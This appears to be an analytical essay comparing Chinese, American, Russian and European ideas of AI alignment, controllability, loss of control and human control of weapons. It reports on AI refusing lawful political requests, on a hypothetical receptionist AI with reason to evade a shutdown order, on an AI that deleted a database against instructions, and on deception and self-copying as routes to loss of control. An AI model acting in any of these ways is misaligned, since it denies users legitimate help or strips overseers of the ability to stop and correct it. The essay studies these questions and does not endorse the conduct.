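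The philosopher Iason Gabriel asked in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) what a system should be aligned with. He distinguished a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values, which can all point in different directions. Suppose a man tells his shopping assistant to order two cartons of cigarettes:

| What the assistant follows | What it does |
|---|---|
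| Instructions | Orders the first two cartons it finds |
| Intentions | Orders his usual brand, to arrive before his holiday |
| Preferences | Orders one carton, because he has always sent the second one back |
| Interests | Suggests nicotine patches |
| Values | Refuses, because the cigarettes are for his 14-year-old nephew |

In the lower rows of the table, the assistant's behaviour depends less on what the user said and more on someone's judgment of what is good. Gabriel thought the main difficulty was finding fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept, rather than discovering the true morality. A government can avoid this difficulty by declaring which values count.

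The best-known survey of the field, *AI Alignment* (2023), comes mostly from Peking University. Ji, Qiu and colleagues define the goal as AI that behaves in line with human intentions and values. They acknowledge that no definition has universal support, and that "human" can mean anything from one person to all of humanity. The team includes researchers at Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Southern California, so the survey is poor evidence of a separate Chinese concept of alignment.

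Ji and colleagues divide alignment into four aims. A system should work reliably in varied and hostile conditions (robustness), reason in ways people can understand (interpretability), respect society's norms and values (ethicality), and let people direct its behaviour and intervene when necessary (controllability).

They link controllability to two research problems, scalable oversight and corrigibility. Scalable oversight means finding ways for people to supervise work that is too difficult for them to check directly. A corrigible system does not resist when people try to shut it down or change its objective. Corrigibility therefore rules out a system that can stop but doesn't, which TS 8200 fails to do.

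### When a machine has reason to accept a stop

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this problem in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), one of several mathematical treatments that Ji and colleagues list. A machine has a plan with a value U to people, which may be positive or negative, and it is unsure which. It can act at once, switch itself off, or let a person decide. Acting is worth the average value of U, and switching off is worth zero. If the person always judges correctly, she allows only good plans, so letting her decide is worth

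E[max(U, 0)]

E is the average over every possibility to which the machine assigns some probability. This average is never less than the value of acting or of switching off, because the person prevents the bad outcomes and allows the good ones.

Suppose an AI system at the hospital in Chengdu wants to move 40 operations to another day. It estimates a 60% chance that this would do 10 points of good and a 40% chance that it would do 10 points of harm. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 points. Leaving the decision to a manager who is always right is worth 6. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, it is worth

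0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

The system does better by deferring to the person who can stop it as long as she is wrong less than 40% of the time. But if it is 99% sure that the plan is good, acting is worth 9.8 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10e, where e is her error rate, so it should defer only if she is wrong less than 1% of the time. The system's incentive to accept being stopped shrinks as it becomes more confident, even if its confidence is misplaced. Corrigibility researchers therefore look for designs that accept correction even when the system has no doubts.

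The game also assumes that the person who can switch the system off wants what is good for the people it serves. That may not hold for the hospital's AI receptionist, which told patients about a new infection. If the health bureau wants to stop the receptionist to avoid embarrassment, its decision is likely to be wrong from the patients' point of view. A receptionist that is well aligned with patients would then have a reason to evade the bureau's order. A developer can remove that reason by making the receptionist obey whoever has legal authority, or by aligning it with the bureau instead of the patients.

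An AI system can therefore be controllable without being aligned, or aligned without being controllable. Ji and colleagues describe an agent that learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player must collect a coin. When researchers moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The researchers could stop the game at any time, so the agent was controllable but had the wrong goal. Conversely, a search drone might lose its radio link behind a mountain and keep looking for missing hikers, exactly as its operator wishes. The drone is aligned by Christiano's definition but does not fully meet the four-part definition, which includes controllability. However, Ji and colleagues describe the four aims as means to alignment, not as ends in themselves.

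### What a Chinese model must refuse, and what it must answer

China has the most detailed official tests of a chatbot's values. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". The party officially lists twelve of these, including democracy, freedom and the rule of law. The tests check whether a model's answers contain forbidden content, not whether the model promotes any of the twelve values.

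The figures are in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document numbered TC260-003, which the committee had released as a draft in October 2023. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed. It took effect in November 2025, and its title in English is the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Both use the same numbers:

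| Test | Questions in the bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of all listed risks |
| Questions to refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | At least 500 | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |

The banks must be updated at least once a month. The 31 listed risks fall into five groups. The first group, violations of core socialist values, has eight entries, which include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and undermining national unity, as well as promoting terrorism, ethnic hatred or pornography. The second group lists nine kinds of discrimination. The other three groups cover commercial violations such as copyright infringement, harm to individuals such as defamation, and inaccurate or useless answers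 in sensitive services such as medicine.

The bank of questions that a model is expected to answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs". A model would fail if it refused to discuss any of these or too often discussed them in a forbidden way. The third test therefore pushes developers towards acceptable answers rather than refusals. In its 2024 text, TC260 went further and asked developers to guide the model towards "positive" content in every conversation.

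A model can pass the test for safe answers even if it gives a forbidden answer to every question about inciting subversion. Only 50 questions in a bank of 2,000 have to be on this subject, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model that got only these wrong would score about 97.5%. It would fail if it got the questions under all eight entries on socialist values wrong, since these make up at least 20% of the bank. Regulators may be stricter in practice. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* cites an account of audits in which CAC teams concentrated on politically sensitive questions.

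The legal weight of the figures has also shifted. In 2024, TC260-003 included all three pass marks as requirements, although it was only a technical document. The 2025 standard keeps the 90% mark in its main text but puts the two refusal rates in an appendix "for reference". The main text still requires providers to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others. A recommended standard can support a presumption of compliance, as Wang and colleagues explain. Developers must register with the CAC before launching a public service, and 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had done so by November 2025, according to CEIAS, a Slovak research institute.

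The standard also covers training, where researchers would say that alignment happens. Developers commonly pay annotators to compare or label a model's answers, then train the model to produce the kind of answers the annotators prefer. Whoever instructs the annotators therefore has a large influence on the model's values. Under the standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, annotators must pass an assessment, at least one reviewer must approve every piece of safety data, and the labelling rules should cover all 31 risks.

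Users have little say in this. They can report problems and opt out of having their questions used for training. But providers must watch for forbidden requests and suspend users who make too many. In 2024 TC260 set the limit at three in a row or five in a day.

### American neutrality and Chinese narratives

The US government has set value requirements too, but for the models it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that sets out two principles for language models in federal use. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that a developer should not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

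This exception gives the user a role that the Chinese standard does not. A federal employee can get a one-sided speech on tax policy by asking for one. But the order also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma, so its idea of neutrality favors one side of an American dispute.

Under procurement guidance that the White House budget office issued in December 2025, agencies must ask suppliers for a way for users to report biased answers and for documents such as the model's usage policy and a description of how it works. There is no official question bank or pass mark. Contracts must include the two principles, and a supplier that breaks them may have to pay for the model's removal. Companies publish their own measures of neutrality. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude scored 94% for political even-handedness on a test the company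 had designed.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced AI, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. This ratio doesn't show how common the problem is, since 12% against 3% and 40% against 10% are both fourfold differences. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, on one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading party claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones.

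In December 2025 CAISI published a "CCP alignment score" for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The score is the average share of the party's talking points that a model's answers agree with. Kimi's score was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored about the same in Chinese. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions since September and warned that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable, so the rise from 12% in September to 26% doesn't show that Chinese models had become more aligned with the party.

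The score is useful to an American agency that worries about Chinese influence, but it doesn't measure neutrality in general. A model that repeated misleading claims by the Russian government or an American party could score zero. NIST's announcement also quotes the US commerce secretary, who concluded that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". This is a sales argument as well as a safety finding, so readers have a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere.

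CAISI's more recent reports on Chinese models have concentrated on other subjects instead of party narratives. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 covers capability and cost. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also covers resistance to hijacking and safeguards against misuse. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concentrates on hacking.

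### Russian knowledge and European rights

The Russian benchmark SLAVA (Sociopolitical Landscape and Value Analysis), from the presidential academy RANEPA, tests political knowledge and political loyalty together. It has about 14,000 questions in Russian, graded by how provocative they are, on subjects such as history, political science and national security. A question about which country Crimea belongs to, unlike one about the date of a battle, would test whether a model accepts the Russian government's position as well as what it knows. A single accuracy score would combine the two.

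SLAVA is a research benchmark, not a legal test. A state-funded institute is due to examine models against Russian law and traditional values, but that examination still exists only in draft rules. Some Chinese benchmarks also mix general knowledge with political subjects. CMMLU, for example, has questions on literature, traditional medicine and traffic rules, but also a "security study" section on China's military and American strategy (China Media Project, 2025).

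EU lawmakers chose fundamental rights, including privacy, equal treatment and freedom of expression, as their standard. Under Article 27 of the AI Act, public bodies and some companies must assess how a high-risk system will affect these rights before they use it. The bank in Lyon will have to do this for its loan software from December 2027. It must describe which people the software affects, what harm they could suffer, and what the bank will do if that harm occurs. Unlike a question bank for chatbots, this assessment would identify the district whose residents rarely get a loan.

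But the assessment covers a particular use of a system, and most political chat falls outside the high-risk category. *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, warns that Europeans could get Chinese government narratives from a chatbot without learning that it runs on a Chinese model. In the agency's tests, developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official slant.

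Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that a DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. Researchers put the same question to a second model, which its makers had trained on the DeepSeek model's outputs, a process called distillation. It answered that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". A model's origin is therefore an unreliable guide to the values of the products that developers build from it.

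### Political refusals across models

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in 100 separate conversations each. They took the topics from posts that Chinese censors had removed, reports by Human Rights Watch and blocked Wikipedia pages. Four models were Chinese and five American, some from 2023 and some from 2025. When the questions were in Chinese, the refusal rates were:

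| Model | Origin | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 60% |
| DeepSeek | China | About 36% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 32% |
| ChatGLM | China | 10% |
| Five GPT and Llama models | United States | 0–2.8% |

The researchers also counted completely inaccurate answers. DeepSeek had the highest rate, at around 22%, compared with 6–10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons. BaiChuan refused the most questions, but its inaccuracy rate was only about 8%, within the American range. DeepSeek and BaiChuan therefore rank in opposite orders on refusals and inaccuracy.

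Pan and Xu considered whether differences in training data could explain the gap in refusals between Chinese and American models. If so, models from both countries should have behaved much more alike when asked questions in the same language. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The gap also narrowed on 30 less sensitive topics, which makes a general lack of skill an unlikely explanation. ChatGLM, which refused least often among the Chinese models, was the only Chinese model tested in a version from before the 2023 rules. This fits the theory that regulation caused the refusals, but it is only one model, and Pan and Xu caution that their study can't establish the cause.

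Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, investigated what triggers refusals in ten newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. They first compared Chinese and American models and found that the gap in refusal rates was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful requests of similar severity.

That result is weaker than it sounds, because the comparison involved only four Chinese and four American models. There are 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four, and if the country labels made no difference, each division would be equally likely to produce the largest gap. About 17 of the 70 produced a gap at least as large as the real one, a p-value of 0.243. Without GPT-4o and Gemini, the gap disappeared (−0.9 points), so an apparent difference between Chinese and American models can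 depend on the inclusion of just two models.

Their second experiment avoids the problem by comparing each model with itself. They wrote 216 requests in the voice of an ordinary citizen, covering 18 topics, all about lawful and peaceful activity. Each request either asked for help organising people or only expressed an opinion, either supported or criticised the government, and was set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place (2 × 2 × 3 × 18 = 216). Only the city names and the word for the government changed between settings, so the same request might mention Beijing and Shanghai, Washington and Atlanta, or the fictional Kingsport and Fairhaven.

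Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China. They were also less likely to help with organising than with criticism, and less likely to help with a peaceful rally *for* the government than with a statement of support. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors often left harsh criticism alone but removed posts that could bring people together. Developers seem to have kept this focus on organising but been less selective than the censors, because the models also refused some plain criticism. The models could tell criticism from organising when the researchers asked them to classify the requests, so a lack of understanding doesn't explain these refusals.

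Liu and colleagues suggest that a company has more to lose from one forbidden answer than from many unnecessary refusals. The Chinese standard's 5% limit on refusing questions from a list that models should answer should discourage such caution, but the list covers facts and opinions and need not include a citizen's request for help with a petition.

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) examined how models answer questions about political figures. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often in Russian, while Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese than in other languages. Models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. Some of these refusals may be innocent, since the researchers sometimes counted it as a refusal when a model replied that it had no information about a person.

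A model can also pick up a government's views without any instruction from that government. Fortune describes a paper in *Nature* in which researchers found that several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media, at rates from 3% to nearly 10%, presumably because their training data included this material. The government need not be that of the developer's own country. CEPA, an American think tank, reports an audit of six models on the war in Ukraine in which some of DeepSeek's answers in Russian endorsed Kremlin claims. The audit had only seven questions, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

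### Does "controllable" mean regime stability?

Some critics conclude from evidence like this that Chinese officials who ask for controllable AI are asking for AI that can't threaten the party's rule. The argument has four premises:

1. The Chinese rules that developers must follow put political security first.
2. "Controllable" AI means AI that is safe in the sense of those rules.
3. When a Chinese document calls for human control, the party has the final say over the humans.
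4. Chinese models behave as one would expect if regime stability were the aim.

China Media Project's Alex Colville makes the best case for the first premise. He cites the order of the 31 risks and a set of sample questions that a body involved in drafting the standard helped to create. The set treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as a possible form of extremism. Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots in English to recommend exchange programmes on Uyghur culture. Two named none and praised the government's work for ethnic minorities, and the third recommended some but added similar praise. This is a small sample, but the larger studies support him. In separate data from the non-profit SpeechMap, China Media Project (2025) found that R1-0528 was DeepSeek's most strictly controlled version up to then.

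The first premise is therefore strong for public chatbots, though many of the 31 risks, such as defamation and age discrimination, would concern regulators in any country. The fourth is well supported by the experiment with city names. If the model avoided only criticism, it would have helped to organise a rally for the government, and if it avoided all politics, it would have treated Beijing like Atlanta. The experiment can't show whether regulators, training data or a company's caution caused the pattern.

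The third premise is plausible as a description of Chinese politics. But it reveals little about AI, because it applies to everything people control in China, including lifts and power stations. The same reasoning would imply that calling a dam "controllable" means it protects the regime.

The argument is weakest at its second premise. The tests of socialist values are tests of safety (安全), and neither standard presents them as a measure of controllability. Chinese documents often use 可控 (controllable) to mean something else, either that a supplier can't cut off its customer or that people can stop an AI system. An official who uses the slogan "safe, reliable and controllable" may well have political security in mind, but the word "safe" already covers that.

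Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment offers the main alternative view, arguing that the meaning of "AI safety" in Chinese policy has widened to include some of the extreme risks that worry researchers abroad. His colleague Scott Singer found "a surprising consensus" among leading Chinese and Western developers on the need for safeguards, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". Colville, who quotes all three, replies that the Chinese developers work under a party whose first priority is political control.

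A document can have two aims, so these positions are less opposed than they seem. TC260's 2024 text, with its question banks on socialist values, also told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans or copy or modify itself, and about the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. Its drafters included a police ministry research institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has since helped write thresholds for loss of control.

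The socialist values came with eight listed risks, at least 400 test questions and a pass mark, while the warning about deception and self-copying was part of a single sentence and had no test attached. The 2025 standard omits the chapter that contained this warning. Later that year, TC260's Framework 2.0 addressed loss of control, but as voluntary guidance. This supports Colville's account of what Chinese regulators enforced up to 2025 and Sheehan's account of where their concerns were heading.

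Outsiders can't easily tell these aims apart, because a developer can use the same annotators and training methods to stop a model from explaining how to make nerve gas and from drafting a petition. The experiment with city names suggests a way to distinguish them. A safeguard against chemical weapons should produce the same refusal whether the user mentions Shanghai or Atlanta. If a model refuses to help with a petition in only one of the two cities, its developer probably didn't add that refusal to protect the user.

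## What happened when experts compared definitions directly

Some American and Chinese security experts have tried asking each other what they mean by "controllable". Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's CISS have run a private dialogue on AI and national security. Diplomats call such talks "Track II" because the participants don't speak for their governments.

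The participants soon noticed that they lacked shared definitions of basic terms. At Brookings' 2025 panel discussion *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*, Colin Kahl, who leads the American team, said this had limited how precisely they could understand each other. They set out to write one glossary but produced two.

### Why there are two lists

The teams discussed their first six terms in Munich in February 2024, among them "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". They compared the definitions that agencies of their own governments had published, rather than looking for a minimal definition that both sides could accept, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Each team released its own list on 30 August 2024. In Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 more risk-related terms and each defined nine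 of them, as Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) records. In January 2026 each team added an entry on loss of control.

Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, had hoped for a joint glossary. She told the panel that the five recognised nuclear powers, which include Russia, had published a glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult talks. If a joint AI glossary took as long, counting from 2019, it would come out in 2029.

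Separate lists also preserve information about how the two sides differ. Both teams could probably have signed a sentence such as "humans should exercise appropriate control over AI", but neither would have learned anything from it. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who joined the terminology group in 2023, similarly said that when the experts discussed "meaningful human control", they were mapping how each side's technological traditions and "security cultures" shaped its understanding, as well as seeking agreement.

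The teams also compared reactions to hypothetical cases. Jacquelyn Schneider, an American expert on war games, wrote scenarios about military AI accidents without revealing whether China or the United States was at fault. In some of the games, Chinese and American participants played on the same team. This method can expose disagreements that similar definitions would hide, because participants have to decide what they would do.

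Neither list is binding. Brookings (2024) states that none of the American definitions is official, and CISS calls its list "interim findings". CISS is based at a university, but its working group has ties to the state. Two of its 14 members work at the military's National University of Defense Technology, and two are retired senior colonels from the National Defense University. The Americans could often quote Pentagon policy, but Schneider said they were still waiting for comparable public statements from the Chinese side. For "intelligent weapons", the Chinese team had to compile an entry from 20 years of scholars' views.

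In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, a principle the dialogue had also endorsed. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helps pay for the dialogue, credited the agreement to the publication of "a common glossary". There was no common glossary, and his foundation's funding means he is not a neutral judge. The presidents may have found it easier to agree because they dealt with one decision and didn't have to define control in general.

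### Controllability in Washington and Beijing

The American list had no entry for controllability in 2024. The team later added one, defining AI controllability as the ability to "understand, regulate, and manage" a system's decision-making and output. A separate entry for governability repeats the Pentagon's principle about detecting unintended behaviour and switching off systems that show it.

In the Chinese list, CISS treats controllability as another name for "human control". People must bring their judgment into the research, development, deployment and use of AI, so that they can direct, supervise, evaluate, suspend or terminate what it does. CISS includes two further elements that the Americans leave out:

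| | US controllability | US governability | Chinese controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Of decisions and output | Enough to detect unintended consequences | Enough to supervise and evaluate |
| Stopping the system | Not mentioned | Disengage or deactivate | Suspend or terminate |
| Who acts | Left open | Left open | Humans |
| Law and ethics | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Control ensures compliance |
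| Responsibility | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Humans are finally responsible |

Suppose the medicine robot in Chengdu stops whenever a nurse presses the red button, but not even its manufacturer can explain why it avoids one corridor. An American evaluator using the Brookings list would call the robot governable but have doubts about its controllability. A Chinese evaluator using the CISS list could well call it controllable, since people can watch it, judge it and stop it. The two evaluators could therefore give opposite ratings for controllability while agreeing on every fact about the robot.

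The Chinese clause on responsibility would stop the hospital from blaming the robot for an accident. But CISS's Chinese text again uses 人类, "humankind", for "humans", so the clause doesn't identify a particular person or organization that a court could fine. The hospital, the manufacturer and the nurse would still have to argue about which of them is responsible.

The clause on legal compliance gives some support to critics who think "controllable" means politically obedient. A chatbot that its operator could halt within a second would be controllable under the international standard, even if it kept giving answers that China's content rules forbid. But CISS expects human control to ensure that a system obeys the law, so an official could argue that the operator doesn't really control that chatbot.

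That is far from enough to show that the word refers to the party's rule. A German regulator would also expect the people in charge of a system to keep it within the law. For the entry, CISS cites two foreign ministry papers, one on military AI and one on AI ethics, and a guide to ethics standards. None of them is a content rule. The English version omits these references, so readers who don't know Chinese can't check where the definition comes from.

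### Two entries on loss of control

The American experts define loss of control as a situation in which humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system. They list misalignment and a capability for deception, self-improvement and self-replication among the possible causes. The drafters of the EU's Code of Practice seem to have had much the same dangers in mind, since their longer list includes all of these. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes that list in full.

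Li Qiang, a scholar of military law, wrote the Chinese entry, Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). He found no established definition of control for AI in Chinese writing, so he started from the word's ordinary meaning, to master something and keep it within bounds. He then drew on a textbook on command and control, which says the controller must be able to assess the thing clearly and correct its course. He treats anything short of this as loss of control. Li concludes that it occurs when an AI system fails to operate in line with the objectives humans intended, *or* when humans can't effectively oversee it and intervene.

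The "or" makes his definition much broader than the American one. He also lists the spread of weapons knowledge as a special kind of loss of control, following TC260's Framework 2.0.

| Case | US entry | Chinese entry |
|---|---|---|
| A model copies itself to a server its developer can't reach | Yes | Yes |
| A search drone loses its radio link but goes on looking for hikers, as intended | Yes | Yes, because nobody can intervene |
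| A dictation tool writes down wrong doses until staff switch it off | No | Yes, because it missed its objective |
| A chatbot obediently explains to a terrorist how to make nerve gas | No | Yes, as loss of control over knowledge |

Li's wording covers every faulty dictation tool, though he probably didn't intend that. The wording of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill in the US Senate covers them too. On this point Li, a Chinese lawyer, is closer to the two American senators than they are to the American experts in the dialogue. The lack of a settled definition also extends beyond China. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public sources, called the term "poorly defined to date".

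Li also suggests applying two tests from international law to AI systems. Courts developed the tests to decide when a state is responsible for what an armed group does, and Li would replace the armed group with an AI system. A state has *overall control* of a group if it helps to organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions, as well as paying, training or equipping it. *Effective control* is narrower and requires proof that the state directly ordered the particular act.

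In the case of the coding system that deleted a company's database against instructions, the company would have had overall control if it had chosen the system, configured it and planned its work. It would not have had effective control of the deletion, because nobody ordered it. Under the effective control test, a company that gives its AI more freedom has less control over what the AI does, and it could use this to escape blame. That would conflict with the principle in the 2024 Chinese list that humans are ultimately responsible, so overall control is the better candidate. Neither test depends on whether anyone can stop the system.

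The English version of Li's entry is also stricter than the Chinese. In the Chinese version, developers "regularly conduct tests" (定期进行测试) to judge whether a model might get out of control, while in the English version they "will be required to" do so. Both versions cite Framework 2.0, which is voluntary.

Chinese and foreign scientists signed a shared definition in Shanghai in 2025. Their statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Apollo Research quotes, describes general-purpose AI systems that "come to operate outside of anyone's control" and pose catastrophic and existential risks. This definition covers only the extreme case, so it leaves out the dictation tool, the drone and probably most incidents that an evaluator will see.

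The American list has another entry of this kind, an "out of control AI-powered military crisis". In one version, a technical failure sets off a chain reaction that no government can halt quickly. In the other, the machines may work as ordered, but governments no longer know which of their own actions will escalate the conflict. If a navy's drone follows a foreign warship as instructed, and neither government can tell whether the other regards this as an attack, the crisis is out of control even though the drone is following orders. This is a military case of the loss of control through disruption that Chin and colleagues describe.

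### Forty-four documents

The glossaries record how two small groups of experts understand a term. For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) studied 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, that governments and companies had written for domestic readers. Researchers fluent in both languages read the originals line by line and tagged each relevant passage with a type of risk or a way of governing AI. They then rated the overlap between the two countries on each topic as "strong" (consistent agreement), "moderate" (partial agreement with notable differences) or "weak" (a fundamental difference).

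Among the main risks, overlap was weak only on privacy. It was strong on reliability but only moderate on model evaluations, because China and the United States want developers to test for different things. In the collection, for example, TC260's 2024 requirements, which include question banks on socialist values, focus on the content of a chatbot's answers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI focused more on what a model could help someone do, such as build a biological weapon.

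Agreement weakened as the topic became more specific, and the method may have made the agreement on reliability look stronger than it is. If a researcher tags a Chinese passage and an American one as "reliability", that shows both governments worry about reliability, but they may not agree on what counts as a failure.

The findings are also getting old. Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents in April 2024, before TC260 had published any version of its safety framework. Many of the American quotations come from Biden's order, which President Trump has since revoked. The researchers wanted to find promising topics for dialogue, so they discuss in detail only the areas of strong or moderate overlap.

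Two of them judged each case of overlap independently and settled disagreements by discussion, but they didn't calculate a formal measure of how often they had agreed. Such measures correct for luck. Suppose two readers each sort 100 passages and each label 90 of them "similar". If they had assigned their labels at random, they would still agree on about 82, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they actually agree on 86, a common measure, Cohen's kappa, is

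κ = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22

On this scale, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so 86% agreement can be much less impressive than it sounds. Siddiqui and colleagues may have agreed far more often than this, but without a figure, we can't tell how much a rating of "strong" depended on who gave it.

### Control over weapons

Neither the glossaries nor this study covers Russia or the EU. China, Russia, the US and the EU all take part in the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, where the meaning of "control" could affect what an army may build. In 2023 governments gave an expert group until 2026 to work out elements of a possible agreement. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block a text.

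Many campaigners want a treaty that requires "meaningful human control", and the European Parliament called in 2018 for a ban on weapons without it. The American list uses a definition by two American scholars, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. Under this definition, people must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon, and know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure the action is lawful. The weapon must also be tested and its operators trained.

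The Pentagon's own directive uses different wording, requiring that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise judgment by choosing the area and time before a launch, but have no control over the weapon afterwards. The word "appropriate" also lets the required level of judgment vary with the situation.

CISS notes that scholars use the term "meaningful human control", but that it is not an official military term in China. CISS takes the phrase to mean that a person confirms the weapon's choices at critical points, such as before a strike. The Chinese version of the list translates "meaningful" as 有目的的, which normally means "purposeful", so the Chinese and English phrases don't mean quite the same thing.

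These readings lead to different conclusions about a warship's automatic gun. The gun shoots at incoming missiles faster than anyone could approve each shot, but a sailor decides when to turn it on and can stop it. It can be under meaningful human control by the American scholars' definition, because a trained person knowingly chose to use it, but not by CISS's reading, because nobody confirms the individual targets.

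China's official position is more permissive than CISS's reading. In a 2022 paper that CISS quotes, Beijing divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should ban, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. An unacceptable weapon has at least these five features:

- It is lethal.
- No human intervenes or has control at any stage of the mission.
- Nobody can stop it after activation.
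- It kills regardless of conditions, situations and targets.
- It learns and extends its abilities beyond what people can predict.

An acceptable weapon always remains under human control, and people can intervene at any time. The ship's gun should qualify, if its use also follows the laws of war. A drone that picks its own targets and can't be recalled, but doesn't learn, fits neither category. It escapes the ban because it lacks the fifth feature, and it isn't acceptable because it can't be stopped. A state could avoid the ban on almost any weapon by adding a stop command. China has a military reason to keep the ban narrow. Its armed forces are pursuing "intelligentisation", and Yuan (2026) describes AI as critical to that effort.

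Translation adds to the confusion. In the Chinese text, people can suspend (中止) an acceptable weapon at any time, while the English version has only "human intervention", which could mean something milder. The English version also translates 可控 as "controllably" in one passage and "manageable" in another.

Russia accepts in principle that people should keep control of autonomous weapons, but its diplomats have argued for years that each state should decide what form that control takes. They consider existing law sufficient and object to "meaningful human control" as a standard. In December 2024, Russia was one of three countries to vote against a General Assembly resolution on the subject.

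| Party | Preferred idea | What it would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Appropriate human judgment over the use of force | Depends on the situation |
| China | A ban on "unacceptable" systems | Weapons with all five features |
| Russia | Human control in a form each state chooses | Nothing beyond existing law |
| European Parliament (2018) | Meaningful human control | Weapons that select and attack targets without it |

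Everyone in the table wants a human role, but they differ over when a person must act and who decides whether the person's involvement was enough. Yang reports in *‘Machine warfare is coming’* that Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, told an audience at Tsinghua that a global convention was unlikely in the short term and called for practical dialogue.

Even the strictest of these ideas may miss a growing use of military AI, in which software proposes a list of targets and an officer approves each one. A human confirms every strike, but may spend as little time on each target as the bank employee in Lyon spends on each loan. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) therefore proposes a definition of AI weapons that includes systems that only advise on decisions.

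### Is defining risk a contest?

Dong Ting, who has attended such meetings, argues in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025) that experts' shared warnings and declarations about AI's dangers don't produce cooperation because defining the risk has itself become a competition. Nuclear weapons have measurable effects such as blast and radiation, she writes, whereas AI is "a blank canvas" that lets each party define the danger in the way that suits it. The United States stresses existential risk from the most advanced models, which makes its own companies indispensable. Europe stresses ethics and trustworthiness, where it can use its experience as a regulator. China calls AI safety a global public good, which challenges Western dominance. Companies do the same when they choose safety benchmarks that favour their own methods.

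There is evidence for this. China's five-feature definition of autonomous weapons would exclude most of the weapons China itself might build. The Pentagon requires "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force, but is free to decide what is appropriate. When the US government measured how often AI models repeat false political claims, it counted claims made by the Chinese Communist Party.

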